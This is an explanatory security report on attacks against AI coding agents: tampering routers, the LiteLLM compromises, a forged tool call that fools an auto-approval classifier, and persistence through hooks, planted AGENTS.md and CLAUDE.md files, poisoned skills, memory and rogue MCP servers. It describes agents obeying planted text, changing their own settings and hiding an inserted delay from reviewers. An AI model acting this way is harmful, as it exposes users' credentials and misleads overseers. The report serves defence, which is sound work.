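| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection from simple tests | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
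| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. One malicious router among 28 shows that paying for access doesn't guarantee untampered replies, but one case is too few to compare the paid and free markets.

The counts for this sample are minimums, because a router that copies a password without using it leaves no trace, and a router that behaves well during a short test may not later.

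The sample does not represent routers in general, however. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The researchers did not test LiteLLM, OpenRouter, or companies' internal gateways. The figure of nine in 428 therefore describes the market for cheap and free access, and we can't apply it to those internal gateways.

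### The decoy routers

Liu and colleagues also investigated how an agent's traffic can reach a router that its user never chose. They first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator or somebody else had reused the key.

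They then set up poorly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and strangers eventually built them into working chains of routers. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 different credentials from 440 Codex sessions.

In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran under auto-approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have replaced a command in any of them, and the agent would have run it without asking for approval. The 91% may not hold for Codex users in general, because these sessions reached the decoys through informal resale of access. The researchers measured only exposure and did not attack any of those 440 users.

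### Do agents run the altered calls?

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and tested whether altered calls would reach four agents intact, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the agents checked whether a reply had changed since the model wrote it. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and calls with a substituted software package did so 99.6% of the time. These figures measure only delivery, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the action afterwards.

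To measure the effect of tampering, Fu and colleagues recorded a model's replies during three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed them to the agents with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. Because the other replies stayed the same, any difference in an agent's behaviour had to come from the insertion. They wrote 400 malicious calls, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, leaking private data and compromising software dependencies. Testing each call on each task gave 1,200 runs per setting.

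The attacks inserted malicious calls in four ways. The crudest replaced the model's whole reply, and another added the malicious call after the genuine ones. The two subtler methods also changed the surrounding text so that the explanation matched the new action.

Under auto-approval, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, whichever method the researchers used. The agents' more restrictive built-in modes did no better:

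- Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to be read-only. The prompt tells the model not to make changes, but the harness still runs a call that the router inserts.
- Some modes use a model to review each action. The review request went through the same router, which could tamper with that too.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the result doesn't show how often an attentive user would catch the attack.

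Users might not notice the tampering from the quality of the work. After an injection, the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. These figures cover only the crudest method.

Luo and colleagues studied a harder attack to spot, in which the agent fixes a bug but the router adds a security flaw to the fix. Their main test used real bugs in Django, a web framework, with five models and 60 runs in total. The altered code failed a hidden security test 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for unaltered code. It passed the public tests, which developers rely on to check that code works, 51.7% of the time, compared with about 60% without tampering. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the security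 flaw.

The same kind of tampering redirected agents on 89.1% of tasks in a benchmark covering ten other professional roles, while direct prompt injection succeeded on 42.6%. Luo and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the two attacks, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and tampering by a router doesn't depend on that.

### The LiteLLM compromise

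Attackers can put their own code into somebody else's router instead of running one themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first upload was at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins its components to specific versions.

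The malicious code searched for environment variables, database passwords, and login keys for servers and cloud services. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run software in containers. SecuriTricks' *AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Poisoning Alert* (2026), summarising an alert from the security company NSFOCUS, reported that when the code found a cluster, it started containers with high privileges there and installed lasting backdoors. VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* likewise described code for moving through such clusters.

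Both versions carried malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. Code in that position could have read every request and rewritten every tool call. The published descriptions of the payload cover theft and spread but don't mention rewritten calls.

Sources disagree about how the attackers got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a news report on the 428-router study, attributes the compromise to dependency confusion. In this attack, a build system downloads a malicious public package because it has the same name as a private one. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, this explanation comes from Liu and colleagues' paper.

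LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer gave a different account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They wrote that their build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying a version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the malicious scanner ran in an environment that contained LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attackers used those credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI.

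In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, JFrog security researchers Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) also traced the incident to Trivy on the day it happened. The next day, Schaumann (2026) named the same apparent route in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a notice to a security mailing list. Dholakia and Jaff described their account as their current understanding, but they had direct access to the build system, and outside researchers agreed with them. Stolen publishing credentials are therefore the better-supported explanation.

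LiteLLM then separated the stages of its build system and began signing its container images. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised the new system as well. LiteLLM reported that its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. The malicious release had a genuine signature because the attackers used the pipeline instead of bypassing it, as they had in March.

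### From a captured gateway to a forged call

In June 2026, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* described three vulnerabilities that together let an ordinary user of a LiteLLM gateway become its administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian's researchers then used the gateway to attack a developer who was running Claude Code through it, a step that nobody had documented in the March incident.

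Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a classifier approves tool calls instead of the developer. The attack went as follows:

1. The developer typed a one-word greeting.
2. The gateway passed the request to the provider and received a normal reply.
3. It replaced that reply with a forged tool call.
4. Claude Code asked the classifier whether the call was safe. This request also went through the gateway, which altered the context so that the call looked acceptable.
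5. Claude Code ran the call, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's computer.
6. The gateway removed traces of the forged call from the next request, so the model did not see them.

Prompt injection could fail at the second step because the model might refuse, but in this demonstration the model's answer made no difference. The demonstration also shows how the automated reviews in Fu and colleagues' tests could fail against a real product.

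The Hacker News (2026) noted that this was a working demonstration, not an attack seen in the wild. Obsidian Security reported the vulnerabilities in February, and LiteLLM had fixed all three by 25 April. The fixes stop attackers from using these vulnerabilities to take over a LiteLLM gateway, but anyone who gains control of a gateway by other means can still forge replies.

The security company Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reported that nearly one in ten publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key. Another flaw, fixed in August, let any user with an account make the gateway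 send its provider keys to a server of their choice.

### Routers that choose the model

Some routers also choose which model answers each request, sending easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger, more expensive model. An attacker can influence this choice without controlling the router, because it depends on the text of the request.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when added text changes which model receives a request. The request can go to a stronger model, which raises costs, to a weaker one, which lowers the quality of the answer, or to one with weaker safeguards, which may answer something the intended model would refuse.

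*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) tested the first of these by generating short texts that made a request appear to need the strong model. A single text could work on any request. The attack was highly successful, and on average it mistakenly moved only 1.2% of requests from the strong model to the weak one. Answers often improved when the strong model was much better than the weak one, so the attacker might be the person sending the request, who gets expensive answers at someone else's expense.

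For agents, a switch to a less resistant model is probably more worrying. Shaikh and Montaruli found that some models follow poisoned tool descriptions far more often than others. Planted text that moved an agent from a resistant model to a vulnerable one would make a second attack much more likely to succeed. Outsiders may be able to supply such text, because agents' requests include tool results.

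### Checks on the user's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without help from a provider or router. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log stores requests, replies and a fingerprint of each reply so investigators can work out what a router had access to.

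| Type of attack | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Altered command | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged |
| Substituted package | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged |
| Attack that stays hidden at first | not measured | 50.9% flagged |
| False alarms on harmless calls | 1.0% | 6.7% |

All these figures come from synthetic examples the researchers generated. When they set the screening to a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 43.5% of altered commands and almost no substituted packages. The log takes up about 1.26 kilobytes per entry and does not block anything.

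The gate had a perfect score in the first test. In a second test, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the gate worked, and the attacks got past it every time. The researchers concluded that the gate is a useful filter for obvious attacks but not a robust defence.

Fu and colleagues got much lower figures even though the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. Their list of approved websites and packages stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of malicious calls, depending on how the router inserted them. Their examples were more varied, which probably explains most of the gap. A call that introduces a bug into a file doesn't have to download or install anything, so such a list may have nothing to check.

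They also had a separate model review each call before it ran. The reviewer contacted its provider directly, so the malicious router could not tamper with it. The reviewer blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of malicious calls. Roughly half of the calls Kimi-2.7 Code blocked were harmless, compared with 9% to 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Defences built for prompt injection only partly protected against router tampering. In Luo and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, four such defences reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to between 45.6% and 52.9%. They also reduced the share of tasks completed from 87.2% to between 37.9% and 71.9%.

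All these checks test whether a call looks harmful. The altered email in the report job looks like any other email, and the harness has no original to compare it with. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that no check on the user's side can prove that a router passed on the model's reply unchanged.

### Signed replies

A provider could supply that proof by signing its replies. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Email providers use a similar method, DKIM, to show that a message has not changed since it left the sender's mail service. Liu and colleagues proposed similar signatures for tool calls, but as of April 2026 they knew of no major provider that offered them.

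Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. It adds one program in front of the model, which signs, and another on the user's computer, which checks. Signing the exact characters of a reply would not work, because honest routers often rearrange fields or change the spacing. The system therefore first reduces each reply to a standard form containing the tool calls, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. For each reply, it signs

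*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*)))

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn, *q* is the request and *c* the part of the reply that the harness executes. The function κ puts each into standard form, and *H* turns the result into a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The program on the user's computer recalculates *b* from the request it sent and the reply it received. If the router has replaced the colleague's address, the fingerprint of *c* no longer matches, and the program rejects the call before the harness runs it.

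Including *q* in the signature also guards against a second attack, in which a router could leave the reply alone and alter the request so that the model itself writes the harmful call. This version redirected agents on 98.9% of tasks in the benchmark of professional roles. A signature that covered only the reply would still be valid, since the model did write the reply.

A router might also remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign its replies. To prevent this, the user's program gets the provider's public key and signing policy through a channel the router doesn't control, and rejects any unsigned reply from a provider whose policy is to sign.

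In tests on a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and it increased response time by 0.0167%. An attack could still disrupt the agent's work. In one set of AgentDojo tasks, agents completed 76.2% under attack with sign-c, compared with 95.2% when nobody was attacking. The router can also block messages, although the user would notice.

A signature does not stop the router from copying passwords, because the router reads them before the provider signs anything. To prevent this, the sign-c design can optionally encrypt the message body, leaving only details such as the model's name readable. Luo and colleagues did not evaluate how well this encryption protects against copying. The main obstacle is adoption, since users cannot get signed replies until their provider supports them.

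### Attested routers

Attested hardware restricts what the router's operator can do, without needing the provider's cooperation. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the program. A user can compare this with the fingerprint of code that someone has inspected.

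In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this to build a router called AEGIS. The agent's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where a small program forwards requests and replies unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing but never receives message text. A program on the user's computer checks the attestation first and sends nothing if the check fails.

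In the researchers' tests, attacks that altered commands, substituted packages, ran only under certain conditions or copied secrets all succeeded on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one, while a model call typically takes around a second.

An attestation proves which program is running but not that the program can be trusted, so someone has to read the code. The part of AEGIS that handles messages is only 851 lines long. The researchers planted ten security faults in it and had coding agents look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. These results are encouraging, but the test was not a full audit.

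AEGIS does not disguise the size or timing of messages, so the router's operator can still observe both. Earlier research reconstructed text from this kind of information while a model streamed its answer, and a router's operator is particularly well placed to collect it. AEGIS's guarantees also assume that the enclave hardware is sound, although researchers have broken enclaves before.

| | Signed replies | Attested router |
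|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it, besides the user | The model provider | The router's operator |
| Altered tool calls | Rejected before they run | Prevented |
| Copied secrets | Not prevented by signing alone | Prevented, apart from what size and timing reveal |
| Router refuses to forward messages | Possible, but visible | Possible, but visible |
| Dishonest provider | Not prevented | Not prevented |

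A malicious operator has no reason to install an attested router, so the protection works only if users refuse to connect to unattested ones. Users buying the cheapest access available may not have that option.

Both methods guarantee at most that the agent receives what the model wrote. If a poisoned description of read_file causes the model to open a private key instead of the report, the provider will sign that call, and an attested router will deliver it unchanged.

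## Malware that rewrites an agent's settings, instructions and memory

A malicious router can affect an agent only while the agent's traffic passes through it. Malware can have a longer effect, which security researchers call persistence, by changing a file that the agent loads every time it starts. In each later session, the agent reads the attacker's text, connects to the attacker's server or runs the attacker's command.

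Removing the malware does not necessarily undo its changes to the agent's settings. Antivirus software can delete a malicious package, but deleting the agent's settings file would also remove settings the user needs. The attacker's line in that file may look just like the lines the user added.

### What an agent loads when it starts

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files that can influence a coding agent into four groups: files that execute commands, files that instruct the agent, files that connect it to other services, and extensions that add third-party code. The table lists the main targets and how a change to each could affect the report job.

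| What the agent loads | What it contains | Possible result in the report job |
|---|---|---|
| List of tool servers | The MCP servers to connect to, and the command that starts each local one | A hostile tool's description enters the context of every session |
| Instruction files | Standing orders for one project or for all of them | The agent copies every summary to an outsider |
| Skills | Instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | The agent follows the attacker's procedure whenever it summarises a report |
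| Start-up commands | Commands that the harness runs at fixed moments | The attacker's program runs before the user types anything |
| The model's address | The server that receives the agent's requests | A hostile router reads the report and rewrites the call to send_email |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent uses a false address for the colleague |

The file's location determines how far a change reaches. A change to a file in a project folder affects everyone who copies the project, while a change to one in the user's home folder can affect every project on that computer.

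The harness runs start-up commands itself, so training a model to resist planted instructions does not protect against them. Such training also does not protect against the command that starts a local tool server or a changed model address. Instruction files and memory have an effect only if the model follows them.

### Settings files that run commands

Claude Code lets a team keep shared settings in the project folder, so that everyone who copies the project gets the same set-up. Anyone who can edit the project can therefore change how the agent starts on other people's computers. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, described three ways to exploit this:

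- A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as the start of a session. The researchers added one that opened the calculator. When they agreed to trust the project folder, the calculator opened without the separate approval that Claude Code requests for ordinary commands.
- Two settings could approve the project's MCP servers in advance. The command that started a server then ran before the user could read the question about trusting the folder.
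- Claude Code contacted the model before the user had answered that question. If the project changed the model's address, the user's API key went straight to the attacker.

Anthropic fixed all three between August and December 2025. It gave users a clearer warning about hooks and made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before starting servers or sending requests. A malicious hook can still run if the user trusts the folder.

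Security researchers and vendors disagree about how much the trust question protects users. Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, found that a file in a rigged project could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into Claude Desktop and VS Code. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports and pointed to the trust question. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that the question gives users "zero protection" because an agent is unusable in a folder they don't trust, so everyone accepts.

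Weizman gave no figures for how often users accept. But users usually have to answer before reading the project's files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu noted that developers treat settings as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) describes the Miasma worm, which affected 121 code repositories. In one of them, a single commit added six files. One was a 4.3-megabyte program that stole login credentials, and the other five were settings files containing the same short command to start it. In total, the worm used seven kinds of settings file, covering Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Some ran the command when a developer opened the folder or started an agent session, and others ran it when the developer installed dependencies or ran tests.

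Miasma fits the earlier definition of ordinary malware, because SafeDep describes nothing that alters what a model reads, concludes or calls. The agent's harness starts the program. A hook could also manipulate the agent, since the hook's output can become part of the context.

Hooks of this kind can outlive the malware that installed them. A developer's post, Coder Legion's *i handed claude code the keys*, described hooks that stayed on disk after the user had removed the malicious package and cleared the package manager's cache. They ran again the next time the user opened the folder.

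A change to the address where an agent sends its model requests is harder to identify as malicious. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's requests to little-known third-party services. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) explains that the setting is meant to let companies use their own gateways, but that the user's login token goes to whatever address it contains. Both files also included an API key, but a user who had chosen to buy access through a reseller would need one too, so the files don't show whether someone installed them without the user's knowledge.

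### The SANDWORM_MODE worm

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported in *SANDWORM_MODE* that it had found a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself, in 19 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Many of the packages had names that developers could easily confuse with those of popular packages. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw, both AI agents.

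The worm started when a program loaded one of these packages. It collected passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency keys, and immediately sent the keys to the attacker. On a developer's computer, it then waited 48 to 96 hours, long enough to outlast most automated malware tests. After that, it used stolen npm and GitHub accounts to spread to other projects.

The worm also targeted the developer's AI assistants by writing a small MCP server into a hidden folder and registering it in the settings of every assistant it could find, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools with ordinary names, for indexing a project, checking code and scanning dependencies. Their descriptions contained instructions for the assistant to gather login keys and other secrets before using each tool, pass them in an extra argument and hide this from the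 user. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the same technique with its addition tool ten months earlier.

The code contained more than the attacker had finished or switched on:

| Function | State in the packages that researchers analysed |
|---|---|
| Stealing credentials directly | Enabled |
| Spreading through npm and GitHub | Enabled |
| Registering the rogue MCP server | Enabled |
| Saving the secrets an assistant passes to the server | Enabled |
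| Sending those saved secrets to the attacker | Researchers found no code for it |
| Rewriting its own code with a local language model | Disabled, with no function to carry it out |
| Wiping the user's home folder | Disabled |

In *SANDWORM_MODE*, a separate analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Raj (2026) traced what happened to secrets that an assistant passed to the server. The server saved them in a local file, and no other part of the worm read that file to send it out. Raj suggested that the feature might be unfinished, or that the attacker planned to collect the file later. Socket described the folder containing the file as storage for later theft.

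Raj nevertheless wrote that the investigation had confirmed "active exploitation". That fairly describes the campaign as a whole, since the attacker published working malware that stole credentials by ordinary means, but it isn't evidence that the attack on AI assistants succeeded. Neither Socket nor Raj identified a developer whose assistant had obeyed the tool descriptions. SecurityWeek's *New 'Sandworm_Mode' Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* didn't either, and it presented the self-rewriting function as active, although Socket had found it disabled.

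Socket concluded that this was a "pre-release build" whose operator was still testing how it spread, although the operator had deliberately distributed it under two accounts. The packages may not have had long to work. Endor Labs' scanner took two to five minutes after publication to flag the ones it detected, and npm later removed all the known packages.

Whether an assistant obeyed would also have depended on its model. The descriptions contained a blatant request for login keys, and Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests found that models differed widely in how often they followed such descriptions.

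The rogue server could remain after a developer deleted the package because its entry was in the assistants' own settings. The developer would also have had to find the hidden folder and remove the entry from each assistant. To persist outside the agent as well, the worm changed the template that the version-control program Git copies into every new project, so that later commits would add the worm's package again.

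CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (July 2026) called the campaign a proof of concept for a new class of attack and reported that it was hard to detect. The company investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough for customer alerts. Coding assistants also start programs, write settings files and contact online services, so the worm's activity closely resembles normal work. A developer reading the settings may detect the worm more easily, because they know which servers they added.

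### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The install instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

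Nobody knew how the file had got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the researchers assumed a browser had downloaded it from a compromised website. Websites can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems normally require the user's approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't apply this protection to plain text.

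The researchers then tested the file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes it as 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install the package, but the file's length and dull tone helped the attack succeed. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

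The change to Codex's settings makes the attack persistent. An instruction file affects only the folder it is in, but the settings file that Codex edited applies to the whole computer. Every later session would load the attacker's server, even in an unrelated project or after the user had deleted AGENTS.md.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file with a different goal. It contained instructions to save a new model address, described as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the address about half the time. Its requests then sent the user's login token to the researchers' server, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, the server could pose as the model and send it commands, as a malicious router can. The file also contained instructions to start a helper agent that would connect to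 the server immediately. This worked in roughly one test in five, and the researchers' code ran before the first session ended.

Press accounts differ on what the 50% measures. Mynavi News reported it as the share of tests in which Claude Code processed remote code, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* as the share in which it completed the whole attack. The figure probably refers to the settings change, because Help Net Security quoted the researchers' figure right after describing that change and gave the lower figure for running code in the same session.

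The two headline rates come from different tests:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The attacker's, found on a customer's computer | The researchers' own |
| Requested action | Add a tool server and install a package | Change the model's address |
| What counted as success | The attacker's command ran | The agent saved the new address |
| Success rate | More than 90% | About 50% |

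These rates don't show which product is harder to attack. A file that installs a package on Codex might fail on Claude Code, and Codex might refuse to change its model address. Each rate also depends on how well the file was written. A fair comparison would give both agents the same requests and permissions, and count the same outcome. The researchers said Claude Code was much harder to fool, which is some evidence of a difference, but they gave no success rate for the original attack on it.

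Forever Security argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is reasonable for instructions about a project, such as how to run its tests, but less convincing for instructions that change the agent's own settings. A harness could require the user's approval for those edits, as Claude Code normally does.

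The exposure could be considerable. About half of Forever's customers ran a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers pay to have their agents monitored, so other users may behave differently.

A malicious package can also write an instruction file itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of a malicious library written by the company's security researchers. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of the agent's summary for reviewers.

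OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, because an attacker with a compromised library can already run code. That is true in the environment where the library runs. But in NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access, and the delay would have reached the project through the agent's own proposed changes. A reviewer who relied on the summary would not have known to look for the delay.

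### Poisoned skills

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for one kind of task. The folder can also include scripts, documents and templates. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* explains that Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, and that attackers have begun to use it.

A skill's instructions can manipulate the model, as a poisoned tool description can, and its scripts can contain ordinary malware. A harmful skill may stay inactive until the user requests a matching task, so a short test on another task could miss it.

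Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra studied files submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. From the beginning of 2026, they observed a steady increase in skill files with risky or malicious instructions. In one file, the attacker instructed the agent to send API keys, access tokens and settings files to an outside address, described this as maintenance, and told the agent not to mention it because the user might find it confusing. The file had been active for nearly two months without any antivirus engine detecting it.

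Another skill contained instructions for an agent to steal Windows credentials and gain higher privileges, along with a disclaimer limiting it to authorised use. It may be a tool for attackers or professional testers rather than a trap for the person who installs it, so it shouldn't count as the same kind of threat as the first skill.

The study gives no totals and notes that some of the samples may have been harmless. A submission to VirusTotal doesn't show that anyone installed the skill or that an agent obeyed it. The evidence shows that malicious skills exist and that ordinary scanners miss some of them, but not how common successful attacks are.

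An attacker also needs the agent to choose the skill. The matched descriptions and prompts discussed earlier make that more likely, but the experiment that tested them measured only selection, not how often a harmful skill would do damage once chosen.

### Poisoned memory

An agent's memory can contain facts about the user, preferences and records of earlier work. Claude Code, for example, reads files called MEMORY.md from the user's home folder and from each project. Cisco pointed out that an attacker who changes these files can make the agent give insecure advice repeatedly, and that developers may pass that advice on to colleagues.

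In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted memory could control which tools an agent used in later sessions. The attacker, who can't edit the memory directly, interacts with the agent in ordinary ways and tries to get it to store a rule, such as always using a particular tool.

The researchers separated storing the rule from acting on it. Let *M* be the agent's memory and *P* the attacker's message. The agent stores a version of the message, which changes the memory to

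*M′* = update(*M*, *P*)

The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task, *x*. The agent retrieved whatever notes seemed relevant and produced a sequence of tool calls:

*τ* = *F*(*x*, retrieve(*M′*, *x*))

Here *F* is the process the agent uses to choose its actions. The attack succeeded only if *τ* followed the attacker's stored rule and broke the system's default safety policy. The conversation was empty, so any deviation in these tests had to come from the memory.

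For the main tests, Xu and colleagues chose 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and created a safe and a risky version of each tool. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As controls, they ran the same tasks with no planted memory and with a harmless one. None of the models broke the safety policy in the control runs.

| Test | What the agent did when the attack succeeded | Success rate |
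|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Used the risky tool instead of the safe one | 97.2–100% |
| Tool order | Broke a required order, such as auditing a payment before making it | 52.8–69.4% |
| Other tasks | Applied the rule to different kinds of work | 97.2–100% |
| Long delay | Still followed the rule after more than 30 rounds | 100% |
| Correction | Returned to the rule after the user had corrected it | 100% |

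The researchers kept the same conversation open for the correction test and for some of the tests on other tasks. Corrections failed because they entered the conversation but did not replace the planted rule in memory, so the agent retrieved the rule again on a later task. A user who notices a strange choice and tells the agent to stop may therefore wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

The agent's standing instructions made the attack easier by telling it to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines, but the success rate on tool choice stayed between 94.4% and 100% after the researchers removed that line. The agents used the risky tools even though the researchers had labelled them as harmful. Adding 100 harmless records to the memory reduced the rate only to 91.7% for GPT-5 mini and 94.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

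Getting the rule into memory was a bigger obstacle. In the main tests, the agent stored the attacker's text almost unchanged. When a model summarised each interaction before storing it, the rule survived in only 61% to 64% of cases. Once stored, the rule worked every time. The very high rates in the table therefore mostly measure how readily an agent obeys a bad memory, rather than how easily an outsider can create one. Malware on the user's computer would avoid this obstacle if it could edit the memory file directly.

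A stored rule such as "always use this tool" is also fairly easy to spot for someone who reads the memory. MemMorph, the earlier attack that planted records without naming a tool, would be harder to find that way.

Xu and colleagues tried a defence that stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the agent that the developer's rules always took priority. With LangChain, it reduced the success rate of tool-choice attacks to 8.3% on GPT-5 mini and 2.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 63.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With LlamaIndex, the rates were 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. Claude's rate was much higher with LlamaIndex than with LangChain, although each rate appears to be based on only 36 tasks.

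Without the instruction about priority, separating the stores cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with LangChain from 97.2% to 50.0%, but left it at 88.9% or higher in the other five combinations of model and framework. Even with the instruction, the agent sometimes retrieved both rules, identified the conflict and followed the attacker's rule. The defence still relied on the model to enforce the ranking, much as role labels do.

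### The backdoored Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, attackers distributed a modified version of the Claude Code extension for code editors. The payload that researchers found was an ordinary remote-access backdoor and did not manipulate the agent.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reported an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in through SSH, a standard system for remote access. It then opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and retried the connection about once a minute. It also sent details of the computer, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold credentials.

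None of this depended on an AI model, and the same code would have worked in a spell-checking extension. The rest of the package looked like the normal Claude Code extension. The incident therefore matches the borderline case of an editor extension that harms the user with its own code, and it produced none of the four effects on the agent. A working backdoor could have let the attacker edit the agent's settings or memory later, but Phorion described no such edits in its analysis.

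The backdoor failed on many computers. The attacker could log in only if the computer's SSH service was running, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to start it. A faulty check also made the code skip the attempt on many Macs. But where the user had already enabled remote login, the attacker's key was ready to use.

A tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on affected users, not a count of the computers the attacker entered.

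The malicious extension came from Cursor's own marketplace, according to Cursor's notice and Ax Sharma of Manifold Security. Phorion had mistakenly reported finding it on Open VSX, a public marketplace that several code editors use, and Sharma disputed this the next day. If Phorion had been right, users of other editors that rely on Open VSX, such as Windsurf, would also have been exposed. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) added that Microsoft had found no evidence of malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm.

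Sharma also noted that the malicious version appeared under the official Claude Code listing, not under an imitation with a similar name. Checking the publisher's name would therefore not have helped.

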